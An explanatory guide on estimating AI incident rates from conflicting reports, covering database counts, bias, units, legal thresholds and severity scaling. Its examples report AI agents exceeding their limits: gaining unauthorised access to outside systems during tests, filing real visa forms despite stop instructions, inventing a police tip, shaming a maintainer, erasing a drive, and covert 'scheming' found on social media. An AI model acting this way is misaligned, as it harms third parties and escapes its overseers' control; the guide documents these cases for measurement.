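# Combining conflicting human reports of AI incidents into a defensible estimate

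## What reports of AI incidents are and why they disagree

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, under a stated definition. A robotaxi collision, a chatbot's dangerous medical advice and a phone scam that uses a cloned voice can all qualify. People learn of these events through reports, because no instrument records them. A report is an account by a user, journalist, company employee, evaluator or official of an incident, or of how many incidents occurred. Reports often disagree about how many incidents there were, how serious they were and what caused them. Anyone who needs an estimate, say for a regulation or an insurance premium, must combine conflicting reports by some rule. Forecasters, medical statisticians and epidemiologists developed most of the available rules for similar problems.

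### One database, two totals

The AI Incident Database is a public archive in which human editors turn submitted news articles into numbered entries. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes the archive's definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Two different totals for 2025 have been published using data from this archive. The technology outlets Voice&Data and TechRound give 346, citing an analysis by the security site Cybernews. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives 362, up from 233 in 2024, and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* repeats the figure of 362.

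The most likely explanation is that the totals were counted at different times. Each entry has an incident date and a later date when an editor created it, and both totals appear to count by incident date. The AI Incident Database's list of additions for December 2024 and January 2025 starts at Incident 856, and the numbering had reached about 1327 by the end of 2025. That is about 470 new entries in thirteen months, too many for a count by entry date to be near 350.

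When incidents are counted by the date they happened, a year's total keeps growing after the year ends. Daniel Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists the 108 entries that the database gained between November 2025 and January 2026. Judging by the dates, entries 1328 to 1361 were added in January, and 17 of those 34 concern events of 2025. An analyst who downloaded the data in early January would have counted about 17 fewer incidents for 2025 than one who downloaded it at the end of the month. The actual gap between the Cybernews and Stanford HAI totals is 16. Neither the coverage of Cybernews nor Stanford HAI gives a download date, so the timing explanation is an inference. But Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that the totals change, including those for past years, and so does Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*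 (2025), which republishes the series.

The count for 2025 kept growing after January. In Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April (2026), 33 of the 109 new entries have 2025 dates, as do 41 of the 148 in his *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July (2026). If 362 was right at the end of January, the total for 2025 was about 436 six months later, a fifth higher, ignoring any entries that editors merged or redated.

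The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects records automatically from public sources and counts far more incidents. Stanford HAI puts the monitor's count at 435 for January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gave approximately 330 a month for 2025. The six-month average works out to about 3,900 incidents a year, eleven times the AI Incident Database's total.

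Much of the difference comes from method. The OECD's monitor uses software to scan news in many languages, while the AI Incident Database relies on editors who apply a threshold of AI involvement and whose material, as Stanford HAI notes, leans toward English-language media and prominent cases. What counts as one incident also varies. One record in the OECD's monitor, *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), summarises an article about a whole year's growth in deepfakes. The AI Incident Database gives individual deepfake scams their own entries, but its Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), the OECD's study of its monitor, sorts the material into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. The data are better suited to measuring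 press attention in this way than to estimating how often harm occurs.

### Who reports, and what they can see

Databases built from news reports contain the incidents that journalists thought worth covering. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025, it held 962 incidents drawn from 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. Such databases give little technical detail and often don't identify the product involved. In the Cybernews analysis of 346 cases, 35 name ChatGPT, 11 each name Grok, Claude and Gemini, and most name no system.

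Users who post about AI incidents online have seen the conversation firsthand, and they report near misses that no newspaper would print. Projects such as the Loss of Control Observatory collect these posts. But a user cannot see how often the same thing happens to others, and a screenshot may leave out the prompt that produced the answer.

Companies have the best information about AI incidents because they hold the logs, the complaints and the number of users, but they also have the strongest reasons to keep it private. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, attributes this reluctance to liability, since a plaintiff may obtain a firm's written record of harms through legal discovery and use it as evidence. He thinks many firms instead collect "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints. Public acknowledgement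 is rare. Richards and colleagues found an official response in 48 of their 962 incidents.

Outside evaluators test a system under conditions they control, so they can repeat a run and report how many attempts failed. They cannot observe how often those conditions arise in ordinary use. A test can also become an incident. The AI Incident Database lists a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI models reportedly compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

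Regulators and courts can compel documents and testimony, but they see few cases and see them late. McGregor points out that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports to the authorities only for the most serious or safety-critical cases. A knife attack on three small boys in Zürich in October 2024 illustrates the delay. The AI Incident Database added an entry on it in September 2026, based on a news article that draws on the indictment, in which prosecutors describe how the accused used ChatGPT in his planning.

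### A model for counts

A simple product describes how incidents become entries in a database:

expected reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting probability

Exposure is the number of uses, users or sessions in which the harm could have occurred. Harm per exposure is the chance that one of these leads to an incident, and the reporting probability is the chance that an incident enters the data. Each incident counts once in the formula, however many articles describe it.

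If a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a month and causes harm in one of every 100,000, it causes 100 incidents a month. If 5% of them reach a database, the expected number of reports is five. If the count then doubles to ten, we can't tell from the count alone whether twice as many people used the chatbot, an update made it twice as dangerous, or a newspaper began to look for cases and the reporting probability rose from 5% to 10%.

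The reporting probability is the product of the probabilities of several stages, from a victim noticing the harm to an editor filing it, and the last of these can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Atherton, an editor, describes how reports of AI-made media around an election in Kosovo led him to search local coverage and then work backward in time. Fifteen entries in the batch for May to July concern Kosovo. Six of them are dated 2025, so his search added six incidents to the 2025 total months after that year had ended. He warns that clusters like this do not measure how often harm occurred.

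### A model for estimates

Some reporters do not add an incident to a list but offer an estimate, for instance of how many incidents there were or how likely a certain failure is. For these a sum is more useful than a product:

report = true value + shared bias + own bias + noise

Bias is error that pushes in one direction. A bias is shared when all the reporters have it, usually because they use the same sources or the same definition. A reporter's own bias comes from that person's habits or interests. Noise is error that varies randomly from one report to the next.

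Suppose that 100 incidents occurred in a country last year, and that three analysts estimate the number from English-language news. The news misses 40 of the incidents, so the analysts share a bias of −40. The first analyst reads the definition loosely and tends to overcount by 6, the second reads it strictly and undercounts by 3, and the third does neither. Coding errors and luck in the search add noise of +4, −5 and +1. The analysts therefore report 70, 52 and 61, which average 61. The true number is 30 above the highest estimate, but a reader might take the range from 52 to 70 as a fair statement of the uncertainty because the estimates seem to agree fairly well.

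More analysts would hardly help. If own bias and noise vary independently between reporters and centre on zero, the mean squared error of an average of *n* reports is

B² + (τ² + σ²)/n

where B is the shared bias, τ the standard deviation of the reporters' own biases and σ that of the noise. With B = −40, τ = 6 and σ = 8, the typical error (the square root of that expression) is 41.2 for one report, 40.4 for three and 40.0 for a hundred. The extra 97 analysts buy less than half an incident of accuracy. Asking one analyst to repeat the work is worth less still, because repetition reduces the noise and leaves that analyst's own bias where it was.

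Taking logarithms connects the two models. The logarithm of expected reports equals the logarithm of the number of incidents plus the logarithm of the reporting probability. When every analyst depends on the same press, the logarithm of the reporting probability is a bias they all share. In the example, the press reports 60% of incidents, so every analyst's estimate starts out 0.51 too low on the natural-log scale.

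Everyday usage blurs the distinction between noise and bias. TIME, writing about a project that uses techniques from disease surveillance to interpret incident data, refers to the "noise" inherent in media reports. Some of it is noise, but the skew toward English-language and high-visibility cases is bias, and more data with the same skew will not average it out. Agreement between outlets doesn't prove much either. Voice&Data and TechRound both report 346 incidents, including 179 that involved deepfakes and 132 that involved fraud, because both retell the same analysis of one database.

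### What the disagreement is about

An estimator should find out why reports conflict before combining them, because the reporters have often answered different questions. The OECD remarks that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention while their share of all AI news has fallen. A commentator who cites the first trend does not contradict one who cites the second. Pooling, which means combining several reports or judgements into one estimate by a stated rule, is useless in such cases and can do damage. For example, the average of 362 and 3,900 is about 2,100, which is not a count of anything. The estimator has to convert the reports so that they answer the same question, or leave some out.

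Conflicts over facts are different because they have one correct answer. Incident 1552 in the AI Incident Database concerns a fatal crash at a home in Texas in which a Tesla driver reportedly said that a driver-assistance mode was engaged. Vehicle logs might show whether it was, and until someone produces them, several independent witnesses are better than one.

People can also accept the same facts and judge them differently. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler after an update that relaxed its filters. Stanford HAI recounts that xAI treated this as a failure of content controls, while critics argued that the decision to weaken the guardrails had made the harm predictable. Checking logs would not settle this disagreement, but a panel of informed judges can rate cause or severity, and their pooled rating has a clear meaning.

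Pooling can thus help with conflicts over facts and conflicts of judgement, but real cases tend to mix these with differences of definition. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly reinforced his distress. What the chatbot wrote is a matter of fact. Whether it contributed to his death is a judgement about cause, and OpenAI denies that it did. Whether the case belongs in a count depends on the definition used, and it meets the AI Incident Database's definition, which requires only an alleged harm.

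### What makes an estimate defensible

An estimate is defensible if an outsider can check what it is meant to measure, what data it uses and how it adjusts them, and if its conclusion holds under reasonable changes to disputed assumptions. A defensible estimate can still be imprecise or turn out to be wrong.

By this test the figures for 2025 support one common claim and not another. The AI Incident Database almost certainly holds more incidents for 2025 than for 2024. One can take 346, 362 or 436 for the later year and the comparison with 233 comes out the same way. To reverse it, the earlier year would need more than a hundred late additions, and the batches from February to July 2026 brought it 14. (Stanford HAI does not state when it fixed the figure of 233, so some earlier additions may be missing from it.)

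The other claim is that AI systems became more harmful per use. The count rose by 55%. Assuming the reporting probability stayed the same, harm per use rose by about 30% if use grew by 20%, and fell by 22% if use doubled. Neither the database nor the OECD's monitor measures use, and the reporting probability did not stay the same, given how much of the total depends on where editors chose to look. The claim is not defensible from either total, because it could be true or false depending on how much use grew.

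## Defining the quantity and converting the reports to common terms

Anyone estimating harm per use must first decide which harm and which use to count. It is best to decide before looking at the reports, because an estimator who looks first tends to adopt whatever the most convenient source counted. The result is the target quantity, the exact number or probability to estimate, with its population, unit, time span and definition.

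### Writing the question

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a question template called SORT. The letters stand for the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes the subject to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. A SORT question has the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?" SORT adapts PICO, a format doctors use to turn a clinical worry into a question that research can answer.

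The question "How often do coding agents destroy people's work?" is vague. A coding agent is an AI system that can write, edit and delete files on a user's computer as it develops software. A SORT version of the question would be: among developers' sessions with a coding agent (S) in which the agent could delete files (O), how many included the deletion of at least one file that the developer wanted to keep (R) between 1 January and 30 June 2026 (T)? Dividing that count by the number of sessions in which the agent could delete files during the same period gives a rate, which is convenient to state per million sessions because the event is rare.

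Under this definition, wiping a folder of 300 files in one session counts once, because the risk event is the session, not the file. A deletion still counts even if the developer later restored the file from a backup. Sessions in which the agent could only read files count in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the subject can be people, systems, pieces of content or conversations, so several questions about the same harm can be equally valid. One could instead ask how many developers lost a file in those six months. If developers average 500 sessions each, a rate of 12 per million sessions and a rate of 6 per thousand developers describe the same facts, though the second sounds far worse.

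A question can also be too narrow for the data. When Mengesha and colleagues search an incident database, they separate full matches from partial ones, which fit only some parts of the question. A question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance would bring up few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases of adults who died or teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the analyst may need to broaden the question.

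### The reference frame behind a figure

Reporters rarely answer the estimator's exact question. Each uses a reference frame, which is the definition, threshold, unit of count, severity scale, denominator and time window behind the figure, whether stated or not. Two people can agree on every fact about coding agents and still publish different rates because their definitions differ, for example when only one of them counts deletions that the user approved by clicking through a prompt. Differences in the other parts of the frame can be much larger.

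The threshold is the least serious event that a reporter will count. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave an unusually clear example in October 2026, when it described its review of old test transcripts. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it first looked for events as severe as the break-ins it had disclosed that summer and found none. Anthropic then searched for less severe cases and found enough for a report. The count rose from zero because the reviewers had lowered the threshold, but a reader who saw only the count would not have known that.

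Even careful analysts can lack a good denominator. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate a trend in fraud with cloned voices only by dividing by the whole population at risk, since nobody knows how many people the fraudsters called. They consider this a weak denominator. A national population hardly changes from year to year, so dividing by it barely changes the trend in the count, and the analyst still can't tell whether fraudsters made more calls or succeeded more often per call.

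### One incident or twenty?

The same disclosure by Anthropic shows how much a count depends on its unit. The press reported in October 2026 that a Claude model under test had filed 20 US visa applications on the State Department's live website. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

The figure of 20 does not seem to have come from Anthropic's report. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts the behaviour into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and does not name the organisations involved, which was the company's choice. PJ Media attributes the visa figures to a State Department official and notes that the department provided them separately, but Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* credits them to Anthropic. Anyone who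 treats Anthropic and the department as two sources that agree on 20 is probably counting one source twice.

According to PJ Media, the model filed 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. The total is 20 when counting applications, two when counting episodes, and one when counting types of failure, since Anthropic puts all wrongly submitted forms in one category. The number of test runs, each being one attempt by a model at a task, could be from two to 20.

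Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two cases from the report that involve forms. In one, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. Matching the second case to the 19 applications and the first to the single one would be a guess. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), uses the singular "a separate incident" for a set of forms that a model sent to one government website.

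The right unit depends on the purpose. An official who has to clear out false applications cares about all 20. An engineer who wants to know how often a model oversteps should count runs, and a safety team looking for faults to fix should count causes. The choice also affects how precise the estimate appears. If events are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of their count is about one divided by the square root of the count. Twenty independent events would give 0.22, so a 95% range would run from about two thirds of the estimate to one and a half times it. But 19 of the applications share one cause and are closer to a single event, which leaves two independent episodes. The standard error is then 0.71, and the range runs from a quarter of the estimate to four times it.

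Anthropic's earlier disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), includes a denominator. It reports three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the details. The company had reviewed 141,006 runs, and six were involved, four of which affected the same organisation. That makes 2.1 incidents or 4.3 runs per 100,000 runs reviewed, and both figures are correct. Counting affected machines would give a different figure, because in one incident a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, according to The Decoder's *anthropic follows openai in admitting its claude models reached out of test*.

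Mengesha and colleagues count both database entries and the harms those entries contain. Because some entries describe one harm and others hundreds, they attach an estimated range of harms to each entry. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, the 12 matching entries for 2025 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. An estimator can keep both counts in the visa case by recording two episodes and 20 applications.

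The count also depends on the time window. The HuffPost Greece article *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* agrees with PJ Media that one application dates from May and 19 from August, but places both months in 2026. A tally for 2026 would therefore include 20 applications on HuffPost's dates and one on PJ Media's. PJ Media's version is the better choice for now because it cites a State Department official, while HuffPost relies on other outlets.

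### What the law requires companies to report

Legal reporting duties will produce counts of their own, and their thresholds are very high. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most computationally expensive models. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or bodily injury
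- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

California law gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a covered incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws apply only to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and neither requires the reports to be published.

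The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, normally within 15 days, and providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that no one has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports, and they think the definition still leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Reporting for high-risk systems will also start late, because an amending law of July 2026 moved the obligations for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported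 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

A death that a chatbot's advice indirectly contributed to could therefore meet the European definition but not California's. The 20 visa applications almost certainly meet neither. California officials said even the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was below the state's threshold.

The White House added a much broader demand on 9 October 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents that involve their models. The Super Intelligence Force, a new federal unit that oversees AI safety, called the process "not optional", but PJ Media notes that its statement did not specify penalties. If the requirement sets no minimum level of harm, each company will have to choose its own threshold, and their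 counts will not be comparable.

When companies report only incidents above a high severity threshold, an estimator must know what share of all incidents exceeds it to estimate the total. Suppose companies comply fully and a state receives no reports in a year. If three qualifying incidents were expected, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%, so three is a reasonable upper limit for the expected number. The corresponding limit for all incidents is 300 if one incident in a hundred qualifies, or 3,000 if one in a thousand does.

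### Severity scales and anchoring vignettes

People who agree on the facts of an incident may still use severity words differently. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The site's filter marked it as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic places the case among events with "minimal real-world impact". The police, quoted in Search Engine Journal, accept that their safeguards limited the impact but insist on the "seriousness" of a machine posing as a witness. If each side had rated the event from 1 to 5, averaging the ratings would have mixed a disagreement about the event with a disagreement about what the numbers mean.

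The political scientist Gary King and colleagues (2004) proposed a remedy in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They had asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in their government. The Chinese respondents reported more, even though Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for seven decades. So the researchers also asked everyone to rate how much say imaginary people had, using short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. One described a man without clean drinking water who cannot vote and suffers in silence. Many Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers measured each answer against the respondent's own ratings of the vignettes, Mexico ranked above China.

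The method carries over to incidents if the reporters rate a few described cases along with the real one. Here an engineer at an AI company and a customer use the same scale, from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very severe):

| Case | Engineer | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette 1: the agent deletes a temporary file, restored within a minute | 1 | 2 |
| Vignette 2: the agent deletes a day's work that has no backup | 2 | 4 |
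| Vignette 3: the agent deletes a shop's customer database, and the shop closes for a week | 4 | 5 |
| The real incident | 3 | 4 |

On the raw scale, the customer rates the real incident as worse than the engineer does, 4 against 3. To rescale, the estimator replaces each rating with its position among that person's own vignette ratings. Three vignettes give seven positions: 1 for a rating below the first vignette, 2 for a tie with it, 3 for a rating between the first and second, and so on up to 7 for a rating above the third. With *J* vignettes there are 2*J* + 1 positions. The engineer's 3 falls between the engineer's ratings of the second and third vignettes, so it becomes 5, while the customer's 4 ties with the customer's rating of the second, so it stays 4. After rescaling, the engineer places the incident slightly higher than the customer does, and both put it at or somewhat above the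 loss of a day's work.

The positions have an order but no fixed spacing, so a median makes more sense than a mean. Ties between vignettes reduce the information in the ratings. If the customer had given both the second and third vignettes a 4, the real incident could be anywhere from position 4 to position 6. King and colleagues also give a statistical model that estimates how groups of people use the scale, so only a sample of respondents has to rate the vignettes.

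Rescaling is valid under two assumptions. Response consistency means that a person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes and the real case. An engineer violates it by judging imaginary products strictly and the company's own product leniently, and the method then makes this bias look like a real difference in severity. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same severity. It fails if the engineer reads "customer database" and thinks of the hours needed to rebuild it, while a lawyer thinks of the privacy claims.

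Tests in health research have found evidence against both assumptions. In *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues used data on older people in England that included self-ratings and objective measures of memory and physical ability. To test response consistency, they used the objective measures to estimate how people applied the scale to themselves and compared this with how they applied it to the vignettes. To test equivalence, they checked whether different kinds of people saw the same distance between two vignettes. They rejected both assumptions for physical and mental functioning, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. Arthur van Soest and colleagues got a more favourable result the same year with Irish students. Using vignettes to correct the students' ratings of their own drinking made those ratings agree better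 with the number of drinks they reported.

It is uncertain how far either result applies to AI incidents, where raters often have money or reputation at stake. A sensible check is whether all groups rank the vignettes in the same order, since a group that reverses two of them has probably understood them differently. Where some aspect of severity can be counted, such as hours of lost work or the cost of repair, it is better to ask for that figure than to use the scale.

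### Four reports of deleted files

This hypothetical example uses the earlier question about coding agents. Four reporters published figures for the same six months, and each found 25 cases. Company A and Company B sell coding agents and report on their own customers. A survey asked 4,167 developers whether an agent had deleted a file they wanted to keep, and 25 said yes. Outside auditors read the logs of 1.25 million sessions.

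| Reporter | Figure as published | Conversion | Cases per million sessions | 95% range from counting error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 25 cases in 12.5 million sessions | 25 ÷ 12.5 | 2 | 1.4 to 3.0 |
| Company B | 25 cases, one per 333,000 sessions | 1,000,000 ÷ 333,000 | 3 | 2.0 to 4.4 |
| Survey | 25 of 4,167 developers, 500 sessions each | 25 ÷ (4,167 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000) | 12 | 8.1 to 17.8 |
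| Outside audit | 25 cases in 1.25 million logged sessions | 25 ÷ 1.25 | 20 | 13.5 to 29.6 |

Each figure is based on 25 cases, so the standard error of its logarithm is about 1/√25, or 0.2. Dividing and multiplying the rate by e^(1.96 × 0.2), or 1.48, gives the ends of its 95% range. On the log scale, the tenfold gap between Company A and the auditors is about eight times the standard error of the difference, so chance variation in the counts can't explain it.

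After the conversion, the audit has the highest rate, although the survey had looked the most alarming because one developer in 167 sounds worse than one session in 50,000. Each conversion depends on assumptions that the estimator should write down next to the result.

Dividing Company A's cases by 12.5 million sessions is correct only if the agent could delete files in all of them. If a fifth were read-only, the exposure is 10 million sessions and the rate is 2.5 per million. To compare Company B's rate with A's, both must use the same definition of "session". Suppose that Company A starts a new session for every task, that Company B starts one only when the user reopens the program, and that one of B's sessions covers four tasks. B's rate is then 0.75 per million sessions of A's kind, which is lower than A's rate instead of higher. Company B also published its count of 25 cases, without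 which a reader could compute the rate from "one per 333,000" but not its standard error.

The survey needs the most adjustment because it counts people, not sessions. The figure of 12 assumes that each affected developer lost files in one session and that developers average 500 sessions. If those who said yes had 1.5 such sessions each, the rate is 18. If instead developers average 300 sessions, the rate is 20, the same as the audit's. The average must be the mean, not the median, because a few heavy users account for a large share of all sessions. The 500 is known in the example but would be an estimate in practice. If it could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way, the standard error of the rate's logarithm would grow from 0.2 to 0.29.

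Simple division also works only because the event is rare. If each session carries the same independent risk *r*, the chance that a developer has at least one case in 500 sessions is

p = 1 − (1 − r)^500

which gives r ≈ −ln(1 − p)/500. With *p* at 0.6%, the formula and plain division both give 12 per million. If 40% of developers had said yes, division would give 800 per million and the formula 1,022, since many of those developers would have had more than one case.

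The audit measures sessions directly, but its result depends on the logged sessions resembling the rest and on the auditor being able to tell from a log which files the developer wanted to keep. A team that agrees to an audit may be more careful than most, or may have agreed because of earlier trouble.

The example also assumes that all four reporters counted the same kind of event. If Company A had counted only files that nobody could recover, its figure would need another conversion. Suppose the auditors found that five of their 25 cases were of this kind. The estimator could then multiply Company A's rate by five, to get 10 per million. But a ratio from so few cases is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.4 on the log scale. Combining this with the original standard error of 0.2 gives 0.45, and a 95% range from about 4 to 24 per million. Company A's converted figure would also depend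 on the audit, so any mistake in how the auditors judged recovery would affect two of the four reports.

### When reports must stay apart

Some reports cannot be converted to the target quantity. A third company might announce 25 complaints about deleted files without saying how many sessions its customers ran, which leaves no way to calculate a rate. The count can still serve as a lower limit on the number of cases, as long as the complaints are genuine and concern separate events. Mengesha and colleagues also use incident databases as a lower limit.

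In a stress test, an evaluator who gives an agent confusing instructions and a nearly full disk might see 25 deletions in 500 runs, or 50,000 per million. To convert this into a rate for ordinary sessions, the estimator would need to know how often developers give confusing instructions with a nearly full disk, and how the agent behaves the rest of the time. The test shows that the failure is possible and what can trigger it. The estimator should report the result as evidence of those two things, alongside the rates but excluded from their average.

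A report may contain a usable trend even if its absolute figures are useless. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods measured the same way. An unknown reporting probability therefore does not distort the trend if it stays constant, but a new law that widened the duty to report would change that probability.

In borderline cases the estimator can try to write down the conversion factor with a range. If experts can say only that the factor lies within ten times their best guess in either direction, the standard error of the converted figure rises from 0.2 to about 1.2. The report would then get about one thirty-fifth the weight of one that needed no conversion in an average weighted by precision, so including it would barely change the result. Mengesha and colleagues use the same cutoff and decline to give an estimate when its plausible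 range spans more than two orders of magnitude.

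## Checking, coding and deduplicating the reports

Even a well-converted report can mislead if the event never happened or if another report describes the same event. An estimator therefore traces each report to someone with first-hand knowledge, links reports of the same event, and codes each event by scoring or classifying it against the definition under written rules. Coders make mistakes, so the estimator also measures how well they agree and corrects the count for their errors.

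### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

AI researchers use "scheming" for an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its users or developers did not intend. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for it in posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The paper also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which only has to be covert or pursue an unintended goal, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction qualifies. The three researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project.

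Their search picked up posts that mentioned AI, used a word associated with scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then removed the clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that scheming-related behaviour explains better than an ordinary error does. The researchers kept posts that scored 5 or more, left out experiments, and merged posts about the same event.

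| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts left after screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.49% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and when the maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him by name. Most of the harm in the data was minor or reversible, though Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a user's entire drive, including years of photographs.

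The count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 incidents in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Over the same period, posts that passed the screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More talk about AI therefore doesn't account for the rise in incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest more capable models, wider use of agents and changes in reporting as possible causes, but don't claim to know which mattered most.

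### Tracing reports to their source

The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory, whose count for July 2026 was widely reported. The News International published *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) on 29 August and *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) 29 minutes later. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă* reported the count in Romanian, and The Insider's *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей* reported it in Russian. Three of the four articles credit The Guardian, which had received the findings from the observatory. An estimator should enter all of this coverage as one report, whose first-hand sources are the users who posted on X.

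The figures also become less precise when outlets retell them. Most outlets give more than 300 incidents for July, nearly double the number for June. The Insider gives 338, but for 9 July to 7 August. An anonymous web page, Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives 306 for July and an increase of 93.67%, which implies 158 for June. These numbers fit the rounded press figures, but anyone who needs exact figures should get them from the centre. If both the 306 and 338 counts are right, the period starting eight days later has about a tenth more incidents.

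It is also unclear what period the running total covers. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents "in 2026", and The Insider also counts from the start of the year. Daily News gives a total of 1,664 by August but no starting date. It says the observatory began in February 2026, whereas The News International dates the monitoring from November, and the data in *Scheming in the wild* begin in October. If the 1,664 include all 698 incidents from the original study, 966 came after 12 March. If they cover only 2026, at least 1,031 came after that date, because at least 65 of the 698 belong to 2025.

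July's 306 incidents work out to 9.9 a day, slightly below the 10.0 a day that the study found for the 32 days to 12 March. July was therefore a record only if one compares calendar months or uses the window with 338 incidents. June had 5.3 a day, about half the late-winter rate. Much of July's doubling was therefore a return to an earlier level, unless the observatory changed its method between March and July.

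The OECD's automated monitor then recorded the press coverage as a new incident. The entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, is dated 29 August 2026 and summarises the observatory's July count. An AI-generated note classifies it as an "AI Incident" because the article describes harms that had already occurred. This is circular counting, and adding the two sources would count the same events twice, first as 300 incidents and then as one. The OECD's entry also can't independently confirm the observatory's figure, because it is based on the same count.

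Such an entry can spread, since researchers build new datasets from old ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 AI incidents that involved children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. The study excluded duplicates, but a project that copied only the monitor's monthly totals would include every circular entry. Datasets built from social media can also repeat news stories. The cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected from X include a lawsuit over a murder-suicide that Reuters had reported, so adding their total to one from a database of news reports could count that case twice.

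The best protection is to record, for each report, where its author got the information, who saw the event, when it happened and what evidence exists. A shared-chat link is better evidence than a screenshot, which a user can doctor. The matplotlib case is unusually well documented because the maintainer wrote his own account and the agent's owner later published its instructions, which did not call for such an attack. For most of the other incidents, the researchers had only a post and its image. They recommend contacting the poster when more depends on the answer.

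### Linking reports of one event

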